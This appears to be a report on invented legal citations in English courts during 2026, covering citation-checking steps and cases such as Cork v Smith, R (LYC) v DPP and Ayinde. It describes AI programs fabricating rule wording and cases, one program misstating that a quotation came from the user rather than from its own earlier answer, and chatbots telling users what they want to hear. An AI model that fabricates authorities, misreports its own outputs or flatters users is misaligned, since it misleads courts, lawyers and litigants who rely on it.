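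| Step | Result in this example | What the step catches |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the neutral citation | A Court of Appeal judgment from 2015 | Invented cases |
| Compare the parties' names | They match | Invented names with real references, and mistyped numbers |
| Find the quoted paragraph | The sentence is there, word for word | Invented quotations and wrong paragraph numbers |
| Read whether it supports the point | It does: the court held the landlord liable although he had no notice of the defect | Misused cases |
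| Check what later courts did | The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2016, in [2016] UKSC 40 | Cases that are no longer good law |

The citation passes four steps and fails the last. AI may not have been involved, since a tenant could make this mistake with an old textbook.

A failed search does not prove that a case is invented, because no free database is complete. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 132 genuine citations were missing from the free American database that the software used, and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 66% of them as false. In England, a sensible next step is to try another database, search for the parties' names, and ask whoever cited the case for a copy, since someone who has read a judgment can usually produce it.

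Checking whether a passage supports the point it is cited for takes the longest. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that the reader must work out whether the passage states the court's ruling or only a non-binding observation. The passage may also come from a dissenting judge, or summarise an argument the court went on to reject. In each case the citation would be misleading even though the quotation was accurate.

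Commercial databases usually show whether a later court has reversed or criticised a decision. Someone without a subscription can search more recent judgments for the case name, which would work here because the Supreme Court's decision has the same name.

For a statute, the checker looks up the Act on the government's legislation website, finds the section, compares the wording and confirms that the section was in force at the relevant time. This check would have exposed the false insolvency rule in a few minutes.

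Software can do some of this work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from legal briefs and gave several models access to search tools. GPT-5 found every invented case and every mismatched name, 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated rulings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. About six in ten of the passages it flagged were not among the known errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, run through the company's coding tool, was right about 76% of the passages it flagged but found only 63% of the errors.

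## Lawyers and prosecutors who relied on invented law

A basic citation check would have exposed most of the invented law in the main 2026 cases, but apparently nobody did one before sending the documents. The best evidence of why nobody checked comes from an insolvency case, because the judge obtained the lawyers' emails, their messages to one another and 59 pages of conversation with an AI program.

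### The insolvency rule in *Cork v Smith*

In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* [2026] EWHC 1199 (Ch), a judgment of 22 May, Mullen (2026) reconstructed the episode almost minute by minute. The application was routine. An insolvency practitioner, a specialist who takes charge of failing companies, was moving to a new firm, and other practitioners had to take over his cases. Judges nearly always approve these "block transfers" without a hearing, and nobody opposes them.

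Solicitors at Pinsent Masons, a large commercial law firm, had drafted the order. It also granted the departing practitioner his "release", which would free him from liability for his past work. Mullen knew that the court could do this for administrators, who take over a company and often try to rescue it. He knew of no express power to do it for liquidators, who close a company down. On 20 March he asked the firm where the power came from.

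The firm replied in a letter dated 30 March that the power was in Insolvency Rule 12.37(5), and set out the supposed wording. The real rule deals with who may apply when one of the outgoing office-holders is an administrator, and does not mention release. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Guardian, refers to an invented quote from "a fictitious statute", which is slightly wrong because the rule exists and only the wording was false.

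Mullen was suspicious because he knew people disagreed about the point, and he had never seen such a clear answer when he had looked at that chapter of the rules from time to time. He read the rule on the government's legislation website and in a textbook. He then checked the neighbouring rules, in case the firm had got the number wrong, and searched all the insolvency rules for phrases from the letter. He found nothing, and his first thought was that an AI had made it up.

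The chat logs showed he was right. A junior associate, called Lawyer A in the judgment, had put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. The program first suggested Rule 12.39, which concerns access to court files. Lawyer A asked about Rule 12.37 instead and got the answer that paragraph (5) expressly covered release. When Lawyer A asked for the exact words, the program produced the false passage, with advice to check it on the legislation website before relying on it.

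Lawyer A emailed the passage to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The associate had once looked for this power herself without finding it, so she assumed Lawyer A had found something she had missed. She did not look up the rule. Ten days later the program drafted the letter to the court, and three people dealt with it in under three hours.

| Time on 30 March | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly after noon | Lawyer A sends the draft to the senior associate and the partner in charge |
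| 1.10pm | The partner, a solicitor for over 25 years, replies that it looks "good to go" |
| 2.10pm | The senior associate, relying on the partner's check, reads it quickly and calls it "fine" |
| 2.27pm | Lawyer A asks the program for the exact words again and gets the same passage, with more advice to check it |
| 2.42pm | The program's last reply recommends copying the real wording from the legislation website |
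| 2.51pm | Lawyer A sends the letter |

In the last of these exchanges, Lawyer A asked where the quotation came from. The program replied that it came from Lawyer A's own message, although the passage had first appeared in one of the program's answers on 20 March. Lawyer A then described the passage as more of a paraphrase. Before sending the letter, Lawyer A removed the quotation marks but left the passage in italics after the words "provides as follows".

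### The second letter

On 14 April Mullen replied that the words did not exist, and Lawyer A went back to the program. It first placed them in Rule 12.37(8), which was also wrong. Lawyer A then pasted in the whole of Rule 12.37, and the program correctly answered that the wording was not in the rule and that the firm should admit this and withdraw the point.

Lawyer A didn't take that advice. The program's next draft contained an "unreserved apology", which Lawyer A had removed. Lawyer A also asked for an explanation of why the firm had referred to paragraph (5) at all. The senior associate, who still did not know about the AI, asked where the passage had come from. Lawyer A told her it was a summary. She replied that the letter should explain that the passage was a conclusion drawn from "X Y and Z" and apologise for the confusion. Lawyer A pasted her message into the program, which filled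 in the placeholders.

In the resulting letter, the firm told the court that the passage "was not intended as a direct quotation" but summarised several parts of the rule. Mullen found this "impossible to accept". He ordered the writer of the letters and the responsible partner to make witness statements, and the firm handed over the chat logs.

Mullen accepted that the partner and the senior associate had not meant to mislead anyone. He was less sure about Lawyer A, whose later chats "might be read as an attempt to create a cover story". But Lawyer A had also typed that "we dont want to mislead", and had copied a supervisor's messages into the program apparently without thinking about them. Mullen thought carelessness might well explain all of it. Mullen made no final findings of fact, because Lawyer A had given no statement and nobody had cross-examined the witnesses.

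Mullen decided that proceedings for contempt of court would be disproportionate. The judgment served as a public reprimand for the firm, the partner and the senior associate. The firm had already reported the matter to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and Mullen listed what the regulator should investigate, chiefly whether Lawyer A had honestly believed each letter to be true. He did not name Lawyer A because he would first have had to invite Lawyer A's representations, which would have taken more court time.

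The clients lost little. New solicitors obtained a slightly different transfer order on 8 May, and Pinsent Masons agreed to pay the extra costs. Mullen added that if the firm had given the real reason in April and apologised properly, he might have done no more than make sure it paid its clients' costs for the first letter.

### The prosecutor's record in *R (LYC) v DPP*

*R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), which Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall decided on 29 October, concerns a 14-year-old boy identified only by initials to protect his identity. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)* (2026), he is charged with raping a child under 13, over an incident when he was 11. He asked the High Court to review the decision to prosecute him, mainly on the grounds that the CPS had failed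 to consider relevant factors and made a procedural error.

Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) takes the dates from the judgment. The CPS decided to charge the boy in October 2025, and his solicitors asked for a review in February 2026. On 21 April 2026 a senior crown prosecutor decided to continue the case, in written reasons that referred three times to the nonexistent *R v J*. Six days later the Chief Crown Prosecutor, a more senior colleague, confirmed the decision.

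Nobody outside the CPS seems to have seen this record until 7 October, 13 days before the hearing, when the CPS emailed it to the boy's lawyers, who found the false references. The anonymity order sets August deadlines for the written stages, so the legal challenge had already been under way for months. If the boy had not challenged the decision, the invented case might have stayed in the file unnoticed.

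The prosecutor admitted the mistake in October. According to the Ukrainian newspaper *Zakon i Biznes*, which relays the Guardian's report, she said she had meant a different, real decision from 15 years earlier. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) attributes this to the newspaper, not the judges, and presents it only as a possibility. If the newspaper is right, the prosecutor may not have used a chatbot. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their ordinary results, and someone in a hurry can copy from one without thinking of it as using AI.

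The judges ruled that the false citation made no difference to the outcome and dismissed the boy's claim. The CPS said it does not use AI to make legal decisions and its staff must check AI output. It carried out an internal review and reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources. Brian Flanagan, a legal academic at Maynooth University in Ireland, considered the error a serious failure, and more troubling because it was made by someone who works for the state, which has so much power.

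*LYC* and *DPP v Micura* are separate cases, although both involve the Director of Public Prosecutions and false citations. Lee included *Micura* among the 13 new entries he published on 28 October, the day before the judges decided *LYC*. A week later *Zakon i Biznes* reported that his list had grown to 101.

The CPS had cited fictitious cases before *LYC*. In February it admitted that one of its lawyers had cited nonexistent decisions in an extradition case, probably because of AI. In July, LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reported that CPS lawyers had put two fake cases in written submissions to the High Court. The July report may concern the extradition case, *Micura* or another matter, so the number of separate CPS incidents is uncertain. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) also treats *LYC* as a repeat.

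### The tax lawyers and the oil companies

The other two main cases are harder to identify because Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian article gives no case names or citations for them.

The dispute between tax lawyers is probably a claim that a barrister named Kamal brought against Dan Neidle, a tax lawyer who writes about tax avoidance. According to Good Law Project, Neidle noticed problems with several cases that Kamal cited in a letter. *Aaronson v Channel 4* did not exist, and Kamal's summary of *Koutsogiannis v Random House*, a real case, was wrong. The reference he gave for another real case, *Riley v Murray*, belonged to *GC v AS*, which is about a mother trying to be reunited with her children in Libya.

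Neidle suspected ChatGPT, so he asked it about the same cases and got the same mistakes. This suggests that ChatGPT was the source but doesn't prove it, because a chatbot can answer a question about an invented case as if the case were real. Getting the same wrong reference for a real case would be stronger evidence, because that is much less likely to be a coincidence.

Kamal accepted responsibility for "errors in that letter" and argued that he had not intended it for use in court proceedings. That is a weak excuse, since a less knowledgeable opponent might have given in because of the letter alone. Bot Mutiny's summary of the tax lawyers' case includes the judge's criticism but no mention of a penalty or of who won.

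In the $21 million dispute between the Nigerian oil companies, the senior judge's name would have given the barrister's invented ruling extra weight. The judge hearing the case warned of "the dangers of relying on the product of AI without verification". The summary does not include the name of the AI tool, who discovered the error, the barrister's explanation or the result.

### Other cases involving lawyers

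AML Legal, a small firm, got into similar trouble in *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop*. *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (Grimshaw, 2026) deals with the firm's use of AI, which came up at an appeal hearing on 3 March. According to Solicitor News, the other side's barrister had challenged the citations before the hearing. The firm then had a barrister write a new skeleton argument, with an admission that the first one contained inaccurate citations.

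The solicitor responsible told the court that a paralegal had done the research and that he had not verified it. He accepted that AI tools may have been used. Judge Grimshaw referred the matter to the Solicitors Regulation Authority but did not start contempt proceedings.

The harshest result of the year came in *SRA v Kumar*, which the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal decided on 25 August. According to Lee, it was the tribunal's first decision about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings. Kumar, a foreign lawyer registered to practise in England and Wales, admitted using generative AI for submissions and letters that cited nonexistent cases. He used it again after the first errors came to light. The tribunal struck him off the Register of Foreign Lawyers. It was also dealing with a separate criminal conviction, but said it would have struck him off for the AI allegation alone, even though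 nobody had accused him of dishonesty.

### Why nobody checked

Some people do not know that AI invents sources. In a High Court claim over £1.5 million that the Cheshire firm IPS Law had held for others, a witness statement for the firm cited irrelevant and nonexistent cases. The text came partly from Google's AI search summaries, and Legal Futures' *Law firm faces claim over £1.5m paid out of escrow* reports that a paralegal had not understood their limitations. The senior associate at Pinsent Masons also told the court that she had not known about hallucinations.

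Ignorance was a weak excuse from a qualified lawyer by 2026. The High Court had warned the profession about invented authorities in its *Ayinde* judgment of June 2025, and Pinsent Masons' AI policy described the problem. Ignorance also doesn't explain Lawyer A's conduct, because the program had repeatedly recommended checking the text, and Kumar had even less excuse the second time.

Poor supervision explains more of these cases. The solicitor at AML Legal passed the research to a paralegal and then used the result without verifying it. UK Human Rights Blog describes *Cork v Smith* as "an unfortunate case of delegation". The partner left the work to his associates, and the more junior of them left it to an AI system. Delegating research is normal, but the supervisors didn't know AI had done the work and didn't ask. Mullen thought someone should have told Lawyer A to check every reference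 from an AI and to tell supervisors when AI had been used.

Trusting a colleague's draft is a slightly different mistake, because it can happen even when several people review the document. The partner assumed that a qualified solicitor would quote a rule only after finding it. The senior associate then read the letter less carefully because the partner had approved it. Neither was obviously lazy, but both approved the letter without checking the rule. The same may have happened at the CPS, where the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed a decision whose written reasons cited *R v J* three times. Such a review is mainly about whether to prosecute, and a senior reviewer may reasonably expect the citations to be right already.

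Faulkner (2026), in *Pinsent's AI Slip-Up Prompts Warnings On Lawyer Oversight*, reported that the case had undermined an "arrogance" among lawyers who thought hallucinations happened only to small firms and inexperienced people. The problem did start with an inexperienced lawyer, but the firm's large size offered little protection, as neither its written policy nor two experienced solicitors stopped it.

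In each case at least one person on the side that produced the document could have caught the problem.

| Case | Who could have checked before it went out | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| *Cork v Smith* | Lawyer A, the senior associate, the partner | The judge |
| *LYC* | The prosecutor, the Chief Crown Prosecutor | The boy's lawyers |
| Kamal's letter to Neidle | Kamal | Neidle |
| The AML Legal appeal | The paralegal, the solicitor | The other side's barrister |
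| The Nigerian oil dispute | The barrister | Not stated in Bot Mutiny's summary |

It makes most sense for whoever first takes the citation from the AI to check it, since that person knows where it came from. Lawyer A could have opened the legislation website on 20 March, and the prosecutor could have searched for *R v J* before writing up her reasons. A supervisor should then ask to see the source itself. Neither Lawyer A nor the prosecutor could have produced one.

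The CPS had one more opportunity to find the error in October, when someone there sent the record to the boy's lawyers, knowing that they would look for weaknesses in it. Checking the record's one invented authority then would not have undone the April decision, but the CPS could have disclosed the error itself.

In three of the five cases, an opponent noticed the problem. Opponents have a strong reason to check citations, because a false one damages the other side's credibility. *Cork v Smith* had no opponent, and Mullen stressed that this leaves a court particularly exposed. Judges handle block transfers among their daily paperwork, with no time set aside for them. If Mullen had accepted the letter, probably no one would have found the mistake.

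### Lord Sales's warning

Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, said recently that the court was "increasingly concerned" about AI. In remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes from the Guardian, he argued that AI's wrong answers are only part of the danger. He also fears that in the long term people may "gradually lose the ability to know whether it has got the answer wrong".

Published judgments include only the errors that somebody noticed, so the fact that the errors in these cases were caught does not count against him. The cases are more useful for showing what people needed to know to notice the errors.

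Some invented cases were easy to detect. The boy's lawyers could establish that *R v J* did not exist by searching for it. A trainee could have done the same, because this depends more on a habit of checking than on legal skill.

Mullen looked up the rule because he knew the area and found the answer surprisingly convenient. A judge new to insolvency work might have seen a neat quotation in a letter from a well-known firm and made the order. Neidle, too, was a lawyer reading about a dispute he knew well.

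The senior associate's mistake fits the warning better than Lawyer A's does. Lawyer A ignored plenty of reminders to check, as careless juniors did long before chatbots. The senior associate had looked for the power and correctly concluded that it did not exist, but she abandoned that conclusion when she read a confidently worded passage that contradicted it. She did not know that the passage came from an AI, so she misplaced her trust in a colleague as much as in a machine.

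The argument in the second letter is harder to assess than the invented rule because it relied on a real one, Rule 12.37(1)(e), which mentions "such other order or direction as may be necessary or expedient". Lawyer A's program generated the suggestion that this wording was wide enough to cover release. Mullen doubted it because he thought the words only let an applicant ask for orders that the court already has power to make. But he had heard no argument on the point and left it open.

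A lawyer has to settle a question like that by reading the rule alongside the statute and deciding what the words can reasonably mean, because no database can answer it. Someone who has always asked a program to do this may have little basis for disagreeing with it. We cannot tell from the 2026 cases whether many lawyers will end up in that position, because most of the people who caught these errors probably learned their law before chatbots existed.

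## People representing themselves

Litigants in person account for 64% of the entries in Lee's list. Most people without lawyers have nobody to read their drafts, whereas senior colleagues at Pinsent Masons and the CPS could have caught the invented law before it went out.

### Why people without lawyers turn to chatbots

People represent themselves mainly because of the cost of a lawyer. Lyle Hopkins, a doctoral student at Oxford, brought a County Court claim after the energy company SSE demanded £1,091 that he did not owe. Rose (2026) reports in *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* that he could not afford a lawyer. Hiring one might not have been worthwhile anyway, because the winner of a small claim usually cannot recover a lawyer's fees from the loser. He prepared the whole case with AI and won.

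Legal aid, the public funding for some people's lawyers, seldom helps. A 2012 Act removed most family disputes between private individuals from the scheme, and Solicitors Journal's *Does AI Help Or Hinder Litigants-in-Person in the Family Court?* links the use of AI in family cases to the gap this left. The family solicitor Lenihan (2026), in *AI and the self-represented litigant*, also blames shrinking legal aid and rising costs. Employment tribunals have no legal aid, according to *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper. It cites 2023 government statistics showing that one case in three involved a litigant in person.

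Tight deadlines can also push people towards AI while leaving them little time to check what it produces. When SSE served evidence late, Hopkins used AI to put together a reply within a day. "AI was the difference between coping and not," he said. In an earlier tax case, Marc Gunnarsson filed a skeleton argument the day before the hearing, and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) found three invented tribunal decisions in it (Scottish Legal News, *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC*).

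The judges recognise in their guidance that people without training are also badly placed to catch errors. Even if they find the right website, they may miss a mistake. On 4 November the barrister Exall (2026), who writes the blog Civil Litigation Brief, described a case in which AI had added words to real legislation. A litigant who searched for the Act would have found it, and might not have checked its wording.

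Hopkins also noticed that chatbots "tend to want to tell you what you want to hear". A tenant who asks a chatbot to argue her case will probably get that argument, whereas a good solicitor would tell her if the claim was weak. Greenberg Traurig's *AI in the Courtroom* describes *Zzaman*, a 2025 tax decision in which the First-tier Tribunal suggested that litigants ask the AI about weaknesses in their arguments, tell it not to answer when uncertain, and ask it for specific paragraphs of judgments. Asking for paragraphs is probably the most useful, because it gives the litigant something to look up.

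### Three tribunal cases

Omar Rafique, a former director of a restaurant in Worthing, challenged tax penalties in the First-tier Tribunal after HMRC demanded more than £51,200 and warned him he could face bankruptcy. He argued that HMRC had miscalculated the VAT and that he was no longer personally liable because he had resigned as a director. City AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in appeal against HMRC* reports that AI had written several of his main communications and skeleton arguments, and that he had not checked them. Some of the cases he cited did not exist, and others did not support his arguments.

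Judge Biley dismissed the appeal. Rafique was not held in contempt of court, though the judge could have considered it. The judge was sympathetic to the idea that AI "might create a more level playing field", and said that anyone may use it to help write submissions. But the judge added that everyone, "whether legally trained or not", must make sure that what they submit is correct.

In *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others* [2026] EAT 139, Hancox appealed to the Employment Appeal Tribunal after a tribunal struck out his claim, ending it without a full hearing. Employment Cases Update's *practice and procedure* (2026) notes that he used ChatGPT to create a 300-page skeleton argument, although the limit was 20 pages. According to Exall, the document contained 132,000 words, and the appeal tribunal made clear in its judgment of 17 September that the litigant remained responsible for it and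 had to follow the rules.

In *CX v Secretary of State for Justice*, an employment tribunal upheld 21 complaints of discrimination and harassment, some about sex and some about vegan beliefs, and awarded the litigant, CX, £53,782.86. CX then asked the tribunal to reconsider the award and sent four documents totalling 47 pages. Nobody established that CX had used AI. Employment Judge Annand refused the request because she saw no reasonable prospect of changing the decision, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors.

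The judge thought AI appeared to have written the documents, which were long, hard to understand in places and "highly repetitive". These features are weak evidence by themselves, since people wrote long, repetitive letters to courts well before ChatGPT. The Law Gazette mentions neither an admission by CX nor an invented authority. The judge's advice to write one document, "using their own words", applied whether or not AI had written the documents, so she did not need to settle the question.

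### What long documents cost

A judge can expose an invented case in a few minutes, but a very long document takes hours to read even if everything in it is true. Brett Dixon's contrast between three pages from a lawyer and 60 from an AI gives some idea of the difference. Hancox's skeleton argument averaged 440 words a page. If the other documents were equally dense, and a judge read 250 words a minute, they would take roughly this long:

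| Document | Pages | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon's example of a lawyer's document | 3 | 5 minutes |
| The longest skeleton argument Hancox could file | 20 | 35 minutes |
| CX's four documents | 47 | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Dixon's example of an AI's document | 60 | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| Hancox's skeleton argument | 300 | 8 hours 48 minutes |

The real times would be longer, because the judge also has to look up the authorities. The other side's lawyers have to do the same reading, and their client pays for it.

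Much of the extra text is of little use. Dolan and Hill, barristers who write about police law, describe submissions that repeat the same point in slightly different words and treat every possible argument as equally good. The submissions recite legal tests without applying them to the facts, summarise cases without analysing them, and present minor complaints about the evidence as major ones. They often discuss fairness and proportionality at length without addressing the question the court has to decide. Dolan and Hill find that completely invented authorities are less common than real but irrelevant ones.

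Suppose the tenant whose heating failed on 3 January wants compensation because her landlord took until 20 January to repair it. The judge mainly needs to know when she told him and why the repair took so long. A lawyer could cover this in a page, but a chatbot might produce ten pages on landlords' duties, human rights and the importance of warm homes, all of which the judge would have to read to find the date she first phoned her landlord.

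In Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims*, property lawyers describe a surge of long and often meritless AI-generated challenges, including landlord and tenant disputes, planning objections and court challenges to infrastructure projects. They complain that hallucinated law gets mixed up with valid grievances. At least three of the eight cases in Lee's September update have building management companies in their titles, which fits the complaint, but the sample is far too small to measure the problem.

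The best figures come from the employment tribunals. Claims against employers rose by 39% in a year, and the backlog of individual claims rose by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. The judges warned that AI was making submissions longer and more complicated, but the headline goes further and blames AI for the rise in claims. More dismissals would also produce more claims.

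According to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), the backlog had reached about 70,000 by the end of June, and judges describe their evidence on AI and the complexity of claims as anecdotal. Stronger evidence would require comparing the length of claims, and the hours judges spend on them, before and after chatbots became common.

There is even less information about costs. HRreview's *AI claims clog Employment Tribunal as HR faces cost, delays and risk* describes employers paying lawyers more to read and answer longer submissions. Product Law Perspective's *AI Assisted Pro Se Litigation* (2026) gives an actual sum, from a case in the United States. Dela Torre had settled a case with the company Nippon, but came to distrust her lawyer's advice and turned to ChatGPT. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT helped her try to reopen the case and, after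 a judge refused, generated more than 60 further filings. The company says it spent nearly $300,000 responding, or just under $5,000 for each filing. It is now suing OpenAI, so it has a reason to give a high figure.

### Who is to blame

The main argument for treating people who represent themselves the same as lawyers is that their mistakes cost the opponent just as much. An employer who has done nothing wrong, for example, may not see why it should pay for the other side's lack of training. Leathes Prior's *The case of the fake cases* reports a 2025 case in which a judge found that a claimant's false authorities had "undoubtedly added to the burden on the Court and the Respondent", and ordered the claimant to pay 75% of the defendants' reasonable costs.

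It seems unfair to punish people for lacking a skill that takes years to learn. The Court of Appeal considered this in *D (A Child) (Recusal)* [2025] EWCA Civ 1570. A mother representing herself wrote a 60-page letter explaining why she wanted a district judge to step aside from her case. According to the judgment, as quoted in Mumsnet's *If you're a litigant in person be very very careful about using AI*, the father's barrister pointed out in the Court of Appeal that some of the cases in the letter did not exist. The mother's skeleton argument for the appeal cited more invented cases, including "Re M (Paternity: Appeal by Mother)".

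Lord Justice Baker found it "entirely understandable" that people without lawyers use AI, and the court accepted that a mother who had used it had not meant to mislead anyone, according to the Law Gazette. But he also held that she had the same duty as a represented party, the Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* reports. *AI in the family courts*, by julia507, says every party must make sure that any case they cite is genuine and supports their point, and adds that understanding why someone used AI "is not the same as excusing what it produced unchecked".

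The duty is therefore the same for everyone, but the blame for breaching it varies. This is sensible, though one part of the duty is harder to meet than the other. A litigant who has been told once that chatbots invent cases has little excuse for not checking that the cases exist, but even lawyers misread real judgments. It would be harsh to treat Rafique's misuse of real cases as seriously as his use of invented ones, unless he knew he was misusing them.

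Some of the blame may belong to the companies that supply the AI. In its lawsuit, Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without authorisation. In England and Wales, some services now target litigants directly. Grapple Law, for example, generates employment tribunal claims for people without a solicitor. The barrister McIlveen (2026), in *I'm Not Represented — I Just Used an App*, calls the service "entirely unregulated" and notes that its users are still litigants in person. If the claim is badly wrong, the user has to answer for it in the tribunal, and no legal regulator can discipline the service.

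### Whether AI improves access to justice

Two of the country's most senior judges think AI helps people who represent themselves. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil courts as Master of the Rolls, said that AI-written submissions from litigants in person are "often, if not always, more concise". Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told a House of Lords committee that AI "can really help" them with their drafting. Vos's remark seems to conflict with Hancox's 300 pages, but judges are more likely to comment on a terrible document than on a competent one. Vos may also have been comparing AI-written submissions with what litigants used to write themselves, whereas Dixon compared them with a lawyer's work.

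Hopkins's case is the best individual example. He used AI to produce an indexed file of more than 100 pages, a skeleton argument with authorities and a plan for questioning SSE's witness. He corrected several errors in SSE's defence, including its denial that it had received a letter, when its own emails showed it had replied. Although SSE had a barrister, District Judge Walker ruled that Hopkins did not owe the £1,091 and awarded him £750 for distress and inconvenience, plus interest and expenses.

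AI probably also hurt Hopkins's case. He began with an old version of ChatGPT that hallucinated more often, and his claim included £250 for damage to his credit score. The judge rejected the £250 because the law did not appear to recognise such a claim and Hopkins had not proved any loss. Hopkins believes that Claude Fable, a newer model he used later, would have steered him towards a harassment claim instead, for a total of about £5,000. He also turned down a settlement worth more than the court awarded because it required him to keep quiet.

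AI has helped other people on a smaller scale. Ben Chiu won £16,262 from the collapsed law firm Axiom Ince, which did not defend the claim, according to Legal Futures' *“AI has its limits”, tribunal tells ex-Axiom Ince employee*. He had used AI to help draft the calculation of his losses, and the judge accepted part of that calculation. In November 2026, Exall reported that a judge had let successful litigants in person recover the price of an AI subscription from the other side as a reasonable cost of the case.

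More people also seem to be going to court without lawyers, although the evidence comes from the United States. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases in the federal courts. The share of claimants without lawyers rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widespread to 16.94% afterwards. The increase remained after adjustments for earlier trends and differences between the cases, so AI is a plausible cause, but other things also changed over those years.

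The employment tribunal figures don't show whether the growth is in good claims or hopeless ones. A longer queue is partly a sign of success if AI is helping underpaid workers bring good claims that they would once have dropped. But if most of the new claims are hopeless, people with good ones wait longer, including those who also have no lawyer.

The main reply is that AI can make a weak claim look like a strong one. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes between a document that looks legally correct and one that is legally effective. The barrister McKenzie, drawing on experience, writes in *AI-Generated Claims in the Employment Tribunal* that AI-drafted claims can appear comprehensive but often lack the legal structure and precise facts that a tribunal needs. In an earlier case reported in the Law Gazette, a claimant who had used ChatGPT submitted documents that seemed relevant, but her spoken arguments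 were vague, and the judge had the impression that she was "pursuing a claim she does not understand".

In a case that Exall covered in September, a Scottish judge said that AI may prompt people to "say the right things" in their written claims but cannot supply the evidence to prove them. Hopkins won because he had documents to support what he said. Chiu's calculation succeeded where his spoken evidence supported it. Judging from these few cases, AI seems most useful to people who already have good evidence and need help presenting it.

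AI also helps some people more than others. Hopkins is a part-time software engineer with a lot of experience of AI, and he knew to check what it told him. Solicitors Journal suggests that the more technically confident party in a family case could use AI as a weapon. Suppose two separated parents are arguing over where their child should live, and neither has a lawyer. If one uses AI to produce 60 pages overnight and the other struggles to read them before the hearing, the second parent may be worse off than if neither had used AI.

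## What courts can do about false citations

A judge who finds a false citation can respond with anything from public criticism to a referral to the police, but several of these powers apply only to lawyers. The current approach comes from *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, which Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson decided in the High Court on 6 June 2025, together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*.

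### *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*

Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. She gave one of them the neutral citation of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act required the council to provide the accommodation, but the relevant section says only that it "may".

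The council's solicitor wrote twice to Haringey Law Centre, the charity acting for Ayinde, about the missing cases. Forey drafted the reply, which dismissed the problems as "cosmetic errors" and did not explain them. The council had housed Ayinde by the April hearing, but Mr Justice Ritchie still ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

Nobody established that an AI had invented the five cases. Forey denied using AI for her research, though she later suggested that she might have read AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. Sharp and Johnson thought she had either included fake citations deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. They decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because a case against her alone would not let the court examine the people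 who had trained and supervised her.

In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He and his solicitor put 45 citations before the court, and 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the others did not contain the words quoted from them or had nothing to do with the dispute. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, using AI tools among other sources, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The judges called this "extraordinary", but accepted that the solicitor had not known the citations were false. One of the fake decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, who was dealing with the application and so was unlikely to be deceived by it.

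Both cases reached Sharp through the Hamid procedure, named after a 2012 immigration case. It rests on the High Court's inherent power to enforce lawyers' duties to it. A judge who is worried about a lawyer's conduct passes the papers to the judge in charge of such referrals, and the lawyer may then have to explain the conduct in writing and at a public hearing. Mr Justice Linden, who held that role, referred the two cases to Sharp on 12 May 2025, according to her order in *Alharoun v Qatar National Bank* (Sharp, 2025). She and Johnson heard them 11 days later. The court uses the procedure mainly to find out what happened, and then chooses among its other powers.

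The judges held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, such as the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's research. The judges doubted that some of the tips for litigants in the *Zzaman* tax decision, such as telling the AI not to answer when it is unsure, would do much to reduce the risk.

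The judges also wanted the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to act. At future Hamid hearings, the court will ask what those leaders did to make sure their lawyers understood the duty.

### How the Upper Tribunal extended the duty

The Upper Tribunal's decision in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) covers two incidents that Charlotin dates to November 2025. In the first, an immigration adviser had cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal case called *Horleston*. His best guess was that he had clicked on Google's "AI Mode" by accident. When the judges asked Google's AI about *Horleston* in slightly different ways, it named different panels of judges, all of whom could plausibly have been sitting at the time. They concluded that a search engine can be as risky as a chatbot, and that *Ayinde* applies to immigration advisers as well as to solicitors and barristers.

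The second incident involved a solicitor whose brother, a junior caseworker at the firm, had drafted a legal challenge with four wrong citations. The solicitor had not checked the draft. The judges held that supervisors who let a junior's false citations through are likely to be more culpable than lawyers who fail to check their own work, because the supervisors also fail the junior. It made no difference to the judges whether "a hapless trainee" or ChatGPT had made the errors.

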